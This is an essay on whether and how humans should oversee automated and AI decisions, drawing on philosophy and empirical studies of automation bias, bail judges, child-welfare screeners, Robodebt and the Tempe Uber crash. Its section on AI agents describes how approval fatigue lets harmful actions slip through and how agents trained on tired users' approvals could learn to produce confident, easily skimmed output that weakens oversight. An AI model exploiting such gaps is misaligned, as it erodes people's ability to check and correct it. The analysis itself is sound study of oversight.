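In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich questioned whether the responsibility gap exists. He pointed out that the argument for it assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. He rejected this assumption and argued that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

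The benefits program shows why this is plausible. Suppose tests reveal that it wrongly refuses 2 in 100 eligible claimants, and the ministry uses it for 50,000 eligible claims a year. The ministry can then predict about a thousand wrongful refusals a year, though not which claimants they will affect. It could have tested the program for longer, paid claimants while it checked, or kept the old system. So it is responsible for accepting the risk, even though no official foresaw any particular mistake.

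That leaves the kinds of error that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed. These may be nobody's fault, but some harms that people cause are nobody's fault either. As Alrawashdeh says of the woman in the hospital, some patients would not be treated in time even if the guidelines were perfect.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that the idea of a machine that decides without being responsible is incoherent. Either the weapon is a genuine agent and therefore responsible, or its "decisions" are really those of the people behind it. The article concludes that such weapons are not wrong in principle. But this dilemma overlooks agents of some sort, such as toddlers, who can decide without being morally responsible. If a toddler decides to throw a toy out of a window and it dents a car, nobody would hold the toddler morally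 responsible for the damage.

In 2016 John Danaher drew attention to what he called a retribution gap. When a robot hurts someone, people want an individual punished, and there may be no individual who deserves it. But in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, whoever chooses may feel guilty for years, although there was no good option. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare people that guilt.

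Danaher's argument has some force in real dilemmas, but most wrong refusals of benefits are not dilemmas, because the claimant was eligible and the program made a mistake. The relief that officials feel when a machine takes over may also come with a loss for the claimant. Alrawashdeh stresses how much it can matter to someone who has suffered serious harm to face the person responsible and say so.

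Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, treat the responsibility gap as a practical problem. The law could make the manufacturers or owners of self-driving cars fully liable, much as dog owners can be responsible for a dog they do not fully control, or it could require all users to contribute to an insurance scheme. Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that this would not satisfy a desire for retribution, but it would meet many other needs. A claimant whose payments stopped by mistake wants her money back, an explanation, and some assurance that it won't happen again. A parliament can require the ministry to provide all three, whether or not any official deserves blame. The responsibility gap is therefore a good reason to make somebody answerable for the program, but a rather weak reason to have somebody approve each decision.

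### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what kind of control would keep people responsible. Their 2018 paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirements of ownership and responsiveness to reasons. For a machine, these become two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
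- Tracing: it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts their own moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. The sprinkler meets both, since it responds to fire, which is what the owners care about, and an engineer understands how it works. When a caseworker approves 400 refusals a day and sees only the program's recommendation, there is a human in the loop, but both conditions may still be unmet. The program may be reacting to the layout of the form without the caseworker knowing.

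The ministry could check tracking by changing the facts of a case, as in any test of responsiveness to reasons. For tracing, it would need an official who knew how often the program was wrong, about whom, and in what circumstances. Knowing that the program usually works would not be enough. But the official would not have to understand every number in a neural network, just as a hospital manager does not have to understand a surgeon's brain.

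On this account, a machine that is not a moral agent can still be under meaningful control, so its lack of agency alone does not show that a human must decide. But if written rules cannot anticipate every case, a rule-based program will sometimes stop tracking people's reasons, and a person should take over in those cases. The account is less specific about whose reasons the machine should track. Control helps people see who is responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the decisions are fair. For example, a program could carry out the wishes of a minister whose main aim was to discourage people from claiming, and everything it did would be traceable to that minister.

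### Respect for the person judged

The defence that depends most directly on moral agency concerns the person on the receiving end. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that leaving certain decisions to AI degrades human dignity even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as experts. The argument focuses on people such as judges and doctors, who have duties to particular individuals because of their role. Put briefly:

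1. A person facing a life-changing decision by a judge, doctor or similar authority is entitled to recognition as a moral equal.
2. Giving that recognition means taking responsibility for this decision about this person, with an awareness of what it means for their life.
3. AI cannot do that.
4. So in at least some high-stakes cases, people have a right to a human decision.

Susienka calls the second step "bearing the moral weight". The judge or doctor has to endorse the machine's result, not just read it out. The complaint is also that a defendant whose sentence depends on her postcode and her parents' history is treated as a statistic. She is judged on the basis of people who resemble her in a few respects, when she deserved a judgement about herself. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) develops a related worry that killing people with autonomous weapons in war may disrespect their humanity.

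This seems right about a life sentence. Someone who loses their freedom for decades can reasonably expect a human to have considered their case and to stand by the result. But human officials also rely on guidelines and averages, and many already sign letters about people they have never met. Replacing such a signature with software might take away very little recognition.

Deciding accurately is also a way of respecting claimants. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 5 per cent of eligible claimants and the program wrongly refuses 1 per cent. Someone who would lose her flat after a wrong refusal might well prefer the program, and it would be odd to insist on a caseworker for the sake of her dignity. It therefore makes more sense to give claimants a right to request a human decision than to require the ministry to impose one. Susienka leaves the exact boundaries to public debate, but also argues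 that officials who stop making hard decisions lose some of their own dignity, and that citizens may lose the sense that they are responsible for their society. Those concerns would remain even if every claimant chose the program.

### The dispute over building moral machines

If people ought to keep the important decisions, why build machines that reason about morality? Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, think nobody has given a good answer. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, has no moral role either, because it only informs the operator, who decides what to do.

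Van Wynsberghe and Robbins note that people already prevent harm from lawn mowers and lift doors with guards and sensors. They also doubt that a machine could be shown to reason better than people when philosophers disagree about what is right, and they fear that people who left moral reasoning to machines would lose the skill. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

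*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains replies to the critique from eight researchers and commentators. Two of them, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, wanted to build machines that make ethical decisions but are not full ethical agents. They considered the lack of full agency an advantage because the blame for a machine's behaviour would stay with its designers and builders. They also recommended keeping humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics. But they denied that ethics is only about safety, since a robot looking after a child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a car.

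Another contributor, Alan Winfield, agreed that machines with explicit ethical reasoning were not inevitable, but thought a moratorium was premature because only a few laboratory prototypes existed. Companies now sell chatbots that discuss moral considerations with millions of people, so a moratorium would mean withdrawing products already in use.

Formosa and Ryan wanted to decide case by case. They argued that safety is not enough when a machine could prevent harm by acting, when it has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with something else, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine. In these situations a machine may have to make a moral judgement if asking a person is impossible, too slow or inappropriate. Their main example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid hitting someone, when there is no time to consult anybody.

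The car is a decisive objection to requiring a human in the loop everywhere, but it doesn't show that the car must reason morally. Its makers or a regulator could decide beforehand that it should brake and stay in its lane, and its decision would then derive from theirs, as the sprinkler's does. The patient who refuses medicine supports Formosa and Ryan's argument better, because the right response depends on how ill he is, whether he understands the risk and why he refuses, and nobody could list every combination in advance. But a care robot usually has time to ring a nurse.

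The two sides disagree less about oversight than their conclusions suggest. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want people to keep the moral roles, while the Andersons want people to still take the blame. They are divided over whether the software should represent moral considerations at all. A program that weighs hardship may make better recommendations than one that only checks dates, whoever makes the final decision.

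### What public attitudes can prove

Many people share Weizenbaum's discomfort. In nine studies reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that participants disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines can neither fully think nor feel. The aversion persisted even when the decisions turned out well. Limiting the machine to giving advice, or making it seem more expert or more capable of experience, showed some promise in reducing the aversion, but it was difficult to eliminate.

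Later experiments complicate this. Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels found in 2022 that people expect algorithms to maximise some measured outcome, and object to moral trade-offs made in that way. People also objected when human employees had been trained to decide like this. Part of the aversion is therefore to a method that people can also use and that a machine might avoid. In a Dutch survey experiment that Theo Araujo and colleagues published in 2020, people had mixed feelings about automation in general, but often rated particular automated decisions in health, justice and the media at least as highly as those of human experts.

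Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish acceptance from acceptability. People accept apps that track their location, but that does not make the tracking acceptable. Likewise, people's aversion to machine judges is not evidence that machines cannot be moral agents. If the aversion comes from a belief that machines cannot think, it is only as reliable as that belief.

People's attitudes still matter to some of the arguments. Whether an action expresses disrespect depends partly on how people understand it. If nearly everyone feels humiliated by an automated refusal, the ministry has a reason not to send one, even if the feeling rests on a mistake about machines. Public opinion also affects whether a system has consent and whether claimants will trust it enough to appeal. But these reasons could weaken as people get used to machines, while a sound moral argument for the linking premise would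 not.

### What each limit supports

Different limits on machines require different kinds of oversight, and in several cases a human reviewer has the same problem as the machine.

| Limit | What it shows, if sound | Does a human reviewer escape it? | Oversight it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines lack feeling or cannot act for moral reasons | They are not moral agents, though their decisions may be good | Yes | A human decision where the person affected is owed one |
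| All of a machine's rules come from people | People are responsible for what it does | Yes, if adults supply their own rules | Someone answerable for the system |
| No set of rules covers every moral case | Rule-based machines will go wrong in unforeseen cases | Often, given enough time and authority to depart from the rules | A person decides unusual cases and hears appeals |
| No program can judge every possible program | Some questions about software have no general method of solution | Probably not | Proofs about particular systems, time limits and safe defaults |
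| Finding the best decision can take too long | No machine will always find the best plan | No | People decide in advance how good is good enough |
| Reasonable requirements conflict | No decision-maker can meet all of them | No | An open decision about which to give up, then monitoring of errors |
| Models fail some moral tests | A particular model is unreliable at a particular task | Only if people do better at the same task | Approval in advance until the model improves |
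| Good answers may not come from good reasons | Success in tests may not carry over to new cases | Partly, since people's motives are also hidden | Tests with altered facts, and audits after deployment |

The mathematical limits give the least support for keeping a human in the loop. They mostly require people to make choices before the system is put into use, and a caseworker looking at one file is in a poor position to make those choices. The argument for having a person decide individual cases is strongest where the rules don't settle the answer or where the decision will drastically change someone's life.

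### If artificial moral agents existed

Suppose engineers built a machine that was a moral agent and judged benefit claims better than any caseworker. The responsibility gap would narrow because people could blame the machine, although its makers might try to use the machine as an excuse. The argument from respect would weaken too. Susienka doubts that people should hand over their responsibilities even then, because the machine would not share the obligations that humans have to one another.

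Competence would still not give the machine authority. Moor distinguished the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people might be able to make a US president's decisions, but only the person elected has the power to make them. Similarly, a wise and fair stranger could not walk into the ministry and start deciding claims. A parliament might appoint the machine, but it would have to do so openly and be able to end the appointment. If the machine were a moral agent, we might also have obligations towards it. Formosa and Ryan think a conscious machine with free will would deserve rights like ours and might refuse to work for us.

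Even a machine that was a moral agent would need correction. Judges are moral agents, and every decent legal system lets people appeal against their decisions. The need could be even greater with machines, because one program handling every claim may make the same mistake a thousand times, while a thousand caseworkers tend to make different mistakes. The reviewer might not have to be human, since a second machine, developed independently, might catch errors that a tired official would miss. But as long as nobody could be sure that either machine's values were sound, people would need to be able to stop both.

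The law professor Thomas A. Smith raises a less obvious problem in *The Death of Judgment?*, an essay about machines whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) sets out the argument. Following such advice is often rational, but officials who do so throughout their careers, and have to justify themselves only when they depart from it, may lose the abilities that meaningful human control depends on. Immanuel Kant blamed people's dependence on others' judgement partly on a lack of courage. Smith thinks this explanation does not apply here because each decision to defer was sound, so telling officials to be braver will not help.

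Smith distinguishes people who decide for themselves from officials who decide for others. A patient choosing a treatment can decide how much it matters to take part in the choice, but a judge cannot treat taking part as a personal preference, because the litigant is entitled to a decision from an office that is accountable for it. The judge may use a machine's analysis but must adopt it, not merely sign it. This requirement is close to Susienka's demand for endorsement, though it rests on what a public office owes people rather than on a machine's inability to recognise them.

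Smith also warns that a system that prepares the file can determine which questions come up before any official exercises judgement. If the benefits program's summary leaves out a claimant's hospital stay, a conscientious caseworker may reasonably agree with the refusal, and checking the outcome against the summary would not reveal the omission.

Whether sound deference erodes judgement is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how an institution organises the work. The ministry could have caseworkers decide a random sample of claims from the original documents before seeing the program's recommendation, and ask for their reasons whether or not they agree with it. If a caseworker and the program disagreed, a second caseworker could review the claim before any decision took effect, so that the caseworkers' practice would not harm claimants. This would take staff time, and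 as Smith expects, its benefits would become harder to measure as the machines improved.

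## How well human overseers perform

A ministry that pays caseworkers to check automated benefits decisions presumably expects fewer mistakes. Whether the checks reduce mistakes depends on how often the software is wrong, how many of its mistakes the caseworkers correct, and how many of its correct decisions they overturn.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose the program decides a share e of claims wrongly. A reviewer corrects a share c of those mistakes, but also wrongly overturns a share f of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

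e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f,

where e(1 − c) is the mistakes the reviewer misses and (1 − e)f is the mistakes the reviewer adds. Review helps only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they add, so that ec > (1 − e)f. Rearranged, this is

e > f/(c + f).

If caseworkers catch 60 per cent of the program's mistakes and wrongly overturn 3 per cent of its correct decisions, their review reduces the total number of errors only when the program is wrong about more than 0.03/0.63, or about 4.8 per cent, of claims. At those rates, review would reduce errors for an older program that is wrong about 10 per cent of claims and increase them for a newer one that is wrong about 2 per cent.

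| Per 10,000 claims | Older program | Newer program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions before review | 1,000 | 200 |
| Mistakes the caseworkers correct | 600 | 120 |
| Correct decisions they overturn | 270 | 294 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 670 | 374 |

The caseworkers are equally good in both columns. They make the newer program's results worse because it makes so few mistakes that they spoil more correct decisions than they fix wrong ones. For this reason, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the risks of human intervention among those that oversight should reduce.

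A reviewer who overrides at random is as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one, so c = f. Such a reviewer helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time.

The threshold is lower if the mistakes caseworkers correct are worse than the ones they introduce. Suppose caseworkers review only refusals, and a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a payment to someone ineligible. The threshold becomes f/(5c + f), so review is worthwhile if more than about 1 per cent of refusals are wrong.

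The formula treats c and f as fixed. In practice, both can change once a reviewer has seen what the machine recommends.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it responded only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. Psychologists call these misses omission errors. The students with the aid also made commission errors, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice. They followed the aid in about 65 per cent of the cases where its advice was wrong, although the gauges contradicted it.

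Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

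These figures give rough values for c and f. For the very experienced group, c is about 0.46 and f about 0.18, so their review would improve decisions only if the AI was wrong more than 28 per cent of the time. For the inexperienced group the threshold is about 50 per cent, the same as for random overrides. The experiment probably understates how well reviewers would do in a clinic, because the radiologists had to choose among several categories and a near miss counted as wrong. But it suggests that a medical qualification alone does not make someone a good overseer.

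People can also trust machines too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than the person. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, review earlier research on algorithm aversion and its opposite, automation bias. Complex tasks and time pressure tend to increase automation bias, while being accountable to others for one's decisions tends to reduce it. Algorithm aversion weakens when people have some control over the algorithm.

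### Reviewers who are weaker than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation.

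If the ministry's caseworkers now decide every claim, a program's advice would probably improve their decisions, but adding caseworkers to a program that already decides better than they do would probably make its decisions worse. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

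Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was equally accurate at two tasks:

| Task | AI alone (% correct) | People alone (% correct) | Together (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 | 55 | 69 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73 | 81 | 90 |

With the birds, people reduced errors from 27 to 10 per cent, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. With the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

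Explaining the AI's answer or showing how confident it was made no significant difference on average. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Dividing the work this way might do better than having people check all of it, but the evidence is limited. Many of the experiments used short tasks with online workers, and all the experiments predate today's models.

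Those models now outperform many of the people who might review them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science*, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system got 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, while generalist doctors who could use reference materials got 36 per cent right. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent. The Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that doctors without reference materials got 22 per cent right.

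The comparison has limits. 박 cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would handle such difficult cases in a real hospital. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not show what would happen to patients. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in a separate study that included actual cases from a Boston emergency department.

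The Microsoft figures compare doctors and the AI working separately, so they cannot be used to calculate c or f. But because the AI's error rate is 17 per cent, review helps only if c is at least about five times f. A doctor who substituted their own diagnosis whenever they disagreed with the AI would reduce accuracy from 83 to 36 per cent.

A reviewer who is less capable than the AI might still be useful, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. If the AI diagnoses a rare disease, a doctor who would never have thought of it may notice that a blood test has ruled it out. The doctor should override the AI on specific evidence like this, but not because the diagnosis seems surprising.

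### Overseers of a discriminatory machine

Reviewers may have to prevent discrimination as well as mistakes. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested how well reviewers do this. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

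Some professionals received no AI advice. Others received advice from either a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality, or a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those given the generic model's advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without an AI, they favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women. The fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

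Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that people showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The frequent overrides gave little protection because people did not aim them at the discriminatory recommendations, so c in the formula was probably not much higher than f.

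EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Interviews with 13 participants suggest one reason. They tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer could provide that guidance, so the experiment does not show that reviewers with clearer guidance would also fail.

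HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the racial bias in the AI's advice. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so nothing in any one file showed that the AI was wrong. A reviewer could detect the bias only by noticing a pattern across several decisions. Someone who audits a thousand decisions at once is much better placed to spot such a pattern than a reviewer who sees them one at a time.

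### Child-welfare screeners and bail judges

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused errors in the risk scores used in real child-protection cases, where it would be unethical for researchers to plant them. From August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline saw a score from 1 to 20 for most calls before they decided whether to send someone to investigate. If the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would end up in care, the system marked the investigation as mandatory, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. The fault fed wrong data into the model, so the screeners sometimes saw a wrong score.

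De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the decisions in 11,802 cases. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent an investigator in almost 60 per cent of the cases where the score was too low, but in about 30 per cent of the others. After the visits, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The screeners had evidently noticed signs of danger that the score did not reflect.

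They were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They declined 43 per cent of the investigations that the tool wrongly marked as mandatory, but they also declined 34 per cent of all the investigations it marked as mandatory. So they avoided some of the tool's errors partly because they overrode it so often. They were not necessarily careless with the correct scores, since they also had to consider other things, such as whether someone had recently investigated the family.

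De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of the screeners' success to their working conditions. Screeners could still look up the original records, which the fault had not affected, and they had learned the job before the score existed. Staff who had always worked with a score might not do as well. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so the study provides less evidence about large errors.

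Bail judges in a large city on the US east coast did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what happened when these judges overrode an algorithm that predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or commit a new offence if released before trial. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, since strict judges see less misconduct simply by releasing fewer defendants.

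The researchers also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate the risk among those detained by stricter ones.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better to override it at random. The 10 per cent who did better than the algorithm were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and in a survey they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, factors the algorithm did not consider. The less skilled judges overreacted to dramatic events. After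 hearing that another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. An override rate is therefore a very poor measure of the quality of oversight, although it is easy to calculate.

Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. The screeners had correct records when the tool was using wrong ones, so they could catch errors that a working tool would not have made, an advantage most of the judges lacked. The studies also used different standards. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared decisions with what a working tool would have recommended, while Angelova and colleagues compared them with what defendants did. The screeners might look less impressive if researchers could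 know what happened to every child.

### Reasons to agree with the machine

Overseers also have to think about what will happen to them if they are wrong. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released person commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice can use it as an excuse that a judge who went against the advice doesn't have.

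Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny had made the judges more cautious, but apparently no better at using the algorithm. This complicates the earlier finding that accountability reduces automation bias, because people under pressure may make the decision that is easiest to defend.

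Doctors may soon have the same incentive. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, a doctor who thinks the AI is probably wrong might still follow it for legal protection, and c would fall even if the doctor's medical judgement were excellent.

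### Robodebt and the crash in Tempe

Two well-known failures show what can happen when the human overseer is missing or is there mainly in name.

In the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government removed most of the human checks on benefit debts. Its benefits agency had long compared the income that claimants reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. Staff used to investigate about 20,000 discrepancies a year, sometimes by asking employers for payslips. From 2016, an automated system opened up to 20,000 cases a week. Unless claimants could prove otherwise, it assumed that they had earned their annual income evenly over all 26 fortnights.

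Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits in the second half. The system would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at 1,000 dollars a fortnight, and so calculate that she had failed to report 13,000 dollars while on benefits. She would then have to find old payslips and prove that she owed nothing. A caseworker with access to the payslips could have seen the mistake within minutes.

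The government conceded in 2019 that a debt calculated this way had no proper legal basis, and it later repaid or cancelled about 1.7 billion dollars of debts for more than 400,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The missing caseworkers were only part of the problem. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income like this did not fit the law, but senior officials went ahead anyway. Restoring caseworkers would not have helped much if they had to apply the same unlawful method.

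On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The human overseer in the car, safety operator Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show.

Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification of her, and it had no way to recognise a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and a few months earlier it had reduced the crew from two people to one. The investigators gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor safety management and for doing too little about operators' well-known tendency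 to stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was in the position that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can similarly absorb blame, protecting the system and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what the system did. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447.

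The description fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez could have braked, and watching television was a serious failure for someone whose whole job was to watch the road. But Uber chose an arrangement that relied on one person staying alert for hours while almost nothing happened, and people are known to be bad at that. Vasquez may deserve blame, but blaming no one else would leave that arrangement in place for the next operator.

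Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, see a similar danger for workers who correct the mistakes of AI systems advertised as autonomous. The advertising hides their work, yet they may still be liable when something goes wrong.

### Overseers of AI agents

A caseworker who reviews a refusal considers one decision, but the user of an AI agent may have to approve many actions, such as editing a file or running a program, during a single task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

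One of their concerns is approval fatigue, in which users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Another is that an agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than a person can read them, so users take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

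Even an attentive user may not prevent serious harm if an agent proposes many harmful actions, since a single one could delete the only copy of a database. Suppose an agent proposes ten harmful actions in a month and its user has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one action gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

The other worry is loss of skill. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more reliably a machine does a job, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over when something unusual and difficult happens. There is some recent evidence of this in medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, after four Polish clinics introduced an AI that helps doctors find growths during colonoscopies, the doctors found growths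 in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28 per cent before. Bainbridge would have predicted this drop, but the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, the agents will learn to produce output like that. This would weaken oversight further without anyone intending it.

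The paper argues for a position and contains no new data. Some of its evidence is only loosely related to its conclusion, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how developers supervise software agents, says that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. Most earlier work was conceptual or used artificial checking tasks.

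Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only shows results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason not to wait for people to adapt by themselves. But organisations can adapt by changing what they ask people to approve. An agent that can work only on a copy of the database needs far fewer approvals than one with access to the original.

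### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Requiring human oversight may do harm if overseers often fail, as Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. Green finds that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require of them. In Green's view, the policies therefore give a false sense of security and legitimise algorithms that governments should not be using. They also let agencies and software companies shift responsibility to the staff who operate the system.

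Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the proposal and reject it.

The bail study supports Green's pessimism, but the child-welfare study shows that people can sometimes catch a machine's errors. Together, the results are a good argument for Green's remedy, because nobody could have known without measuring that the screeners would do well and most of the judges badly. A ministry that only promised to put a caseworker in the loop would be assuming, without evidence, that the caseworker would catch the machine's errors.

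In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change what the system does, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, control over their own attention and behaviour, and suitable intentions. These conditions help explain the failures. Vasquez could brake and could see the road, but did not keep watching it. A caseworker ordered to apply Robodebt's averaging would have lacked the power to stop it. A judge who follows an algorithm to avoid bad publicity before an election has the wrong intentions.

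According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), overseers who lack such conditions may rubber-stamp decisions and take responsibility for outcomes they could not influence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that training should include cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and that overriding it should not harm someone's career. A caseworker whose manager counts completed claims per hour will soon learn that disagreeing with the program hurts their performance record.

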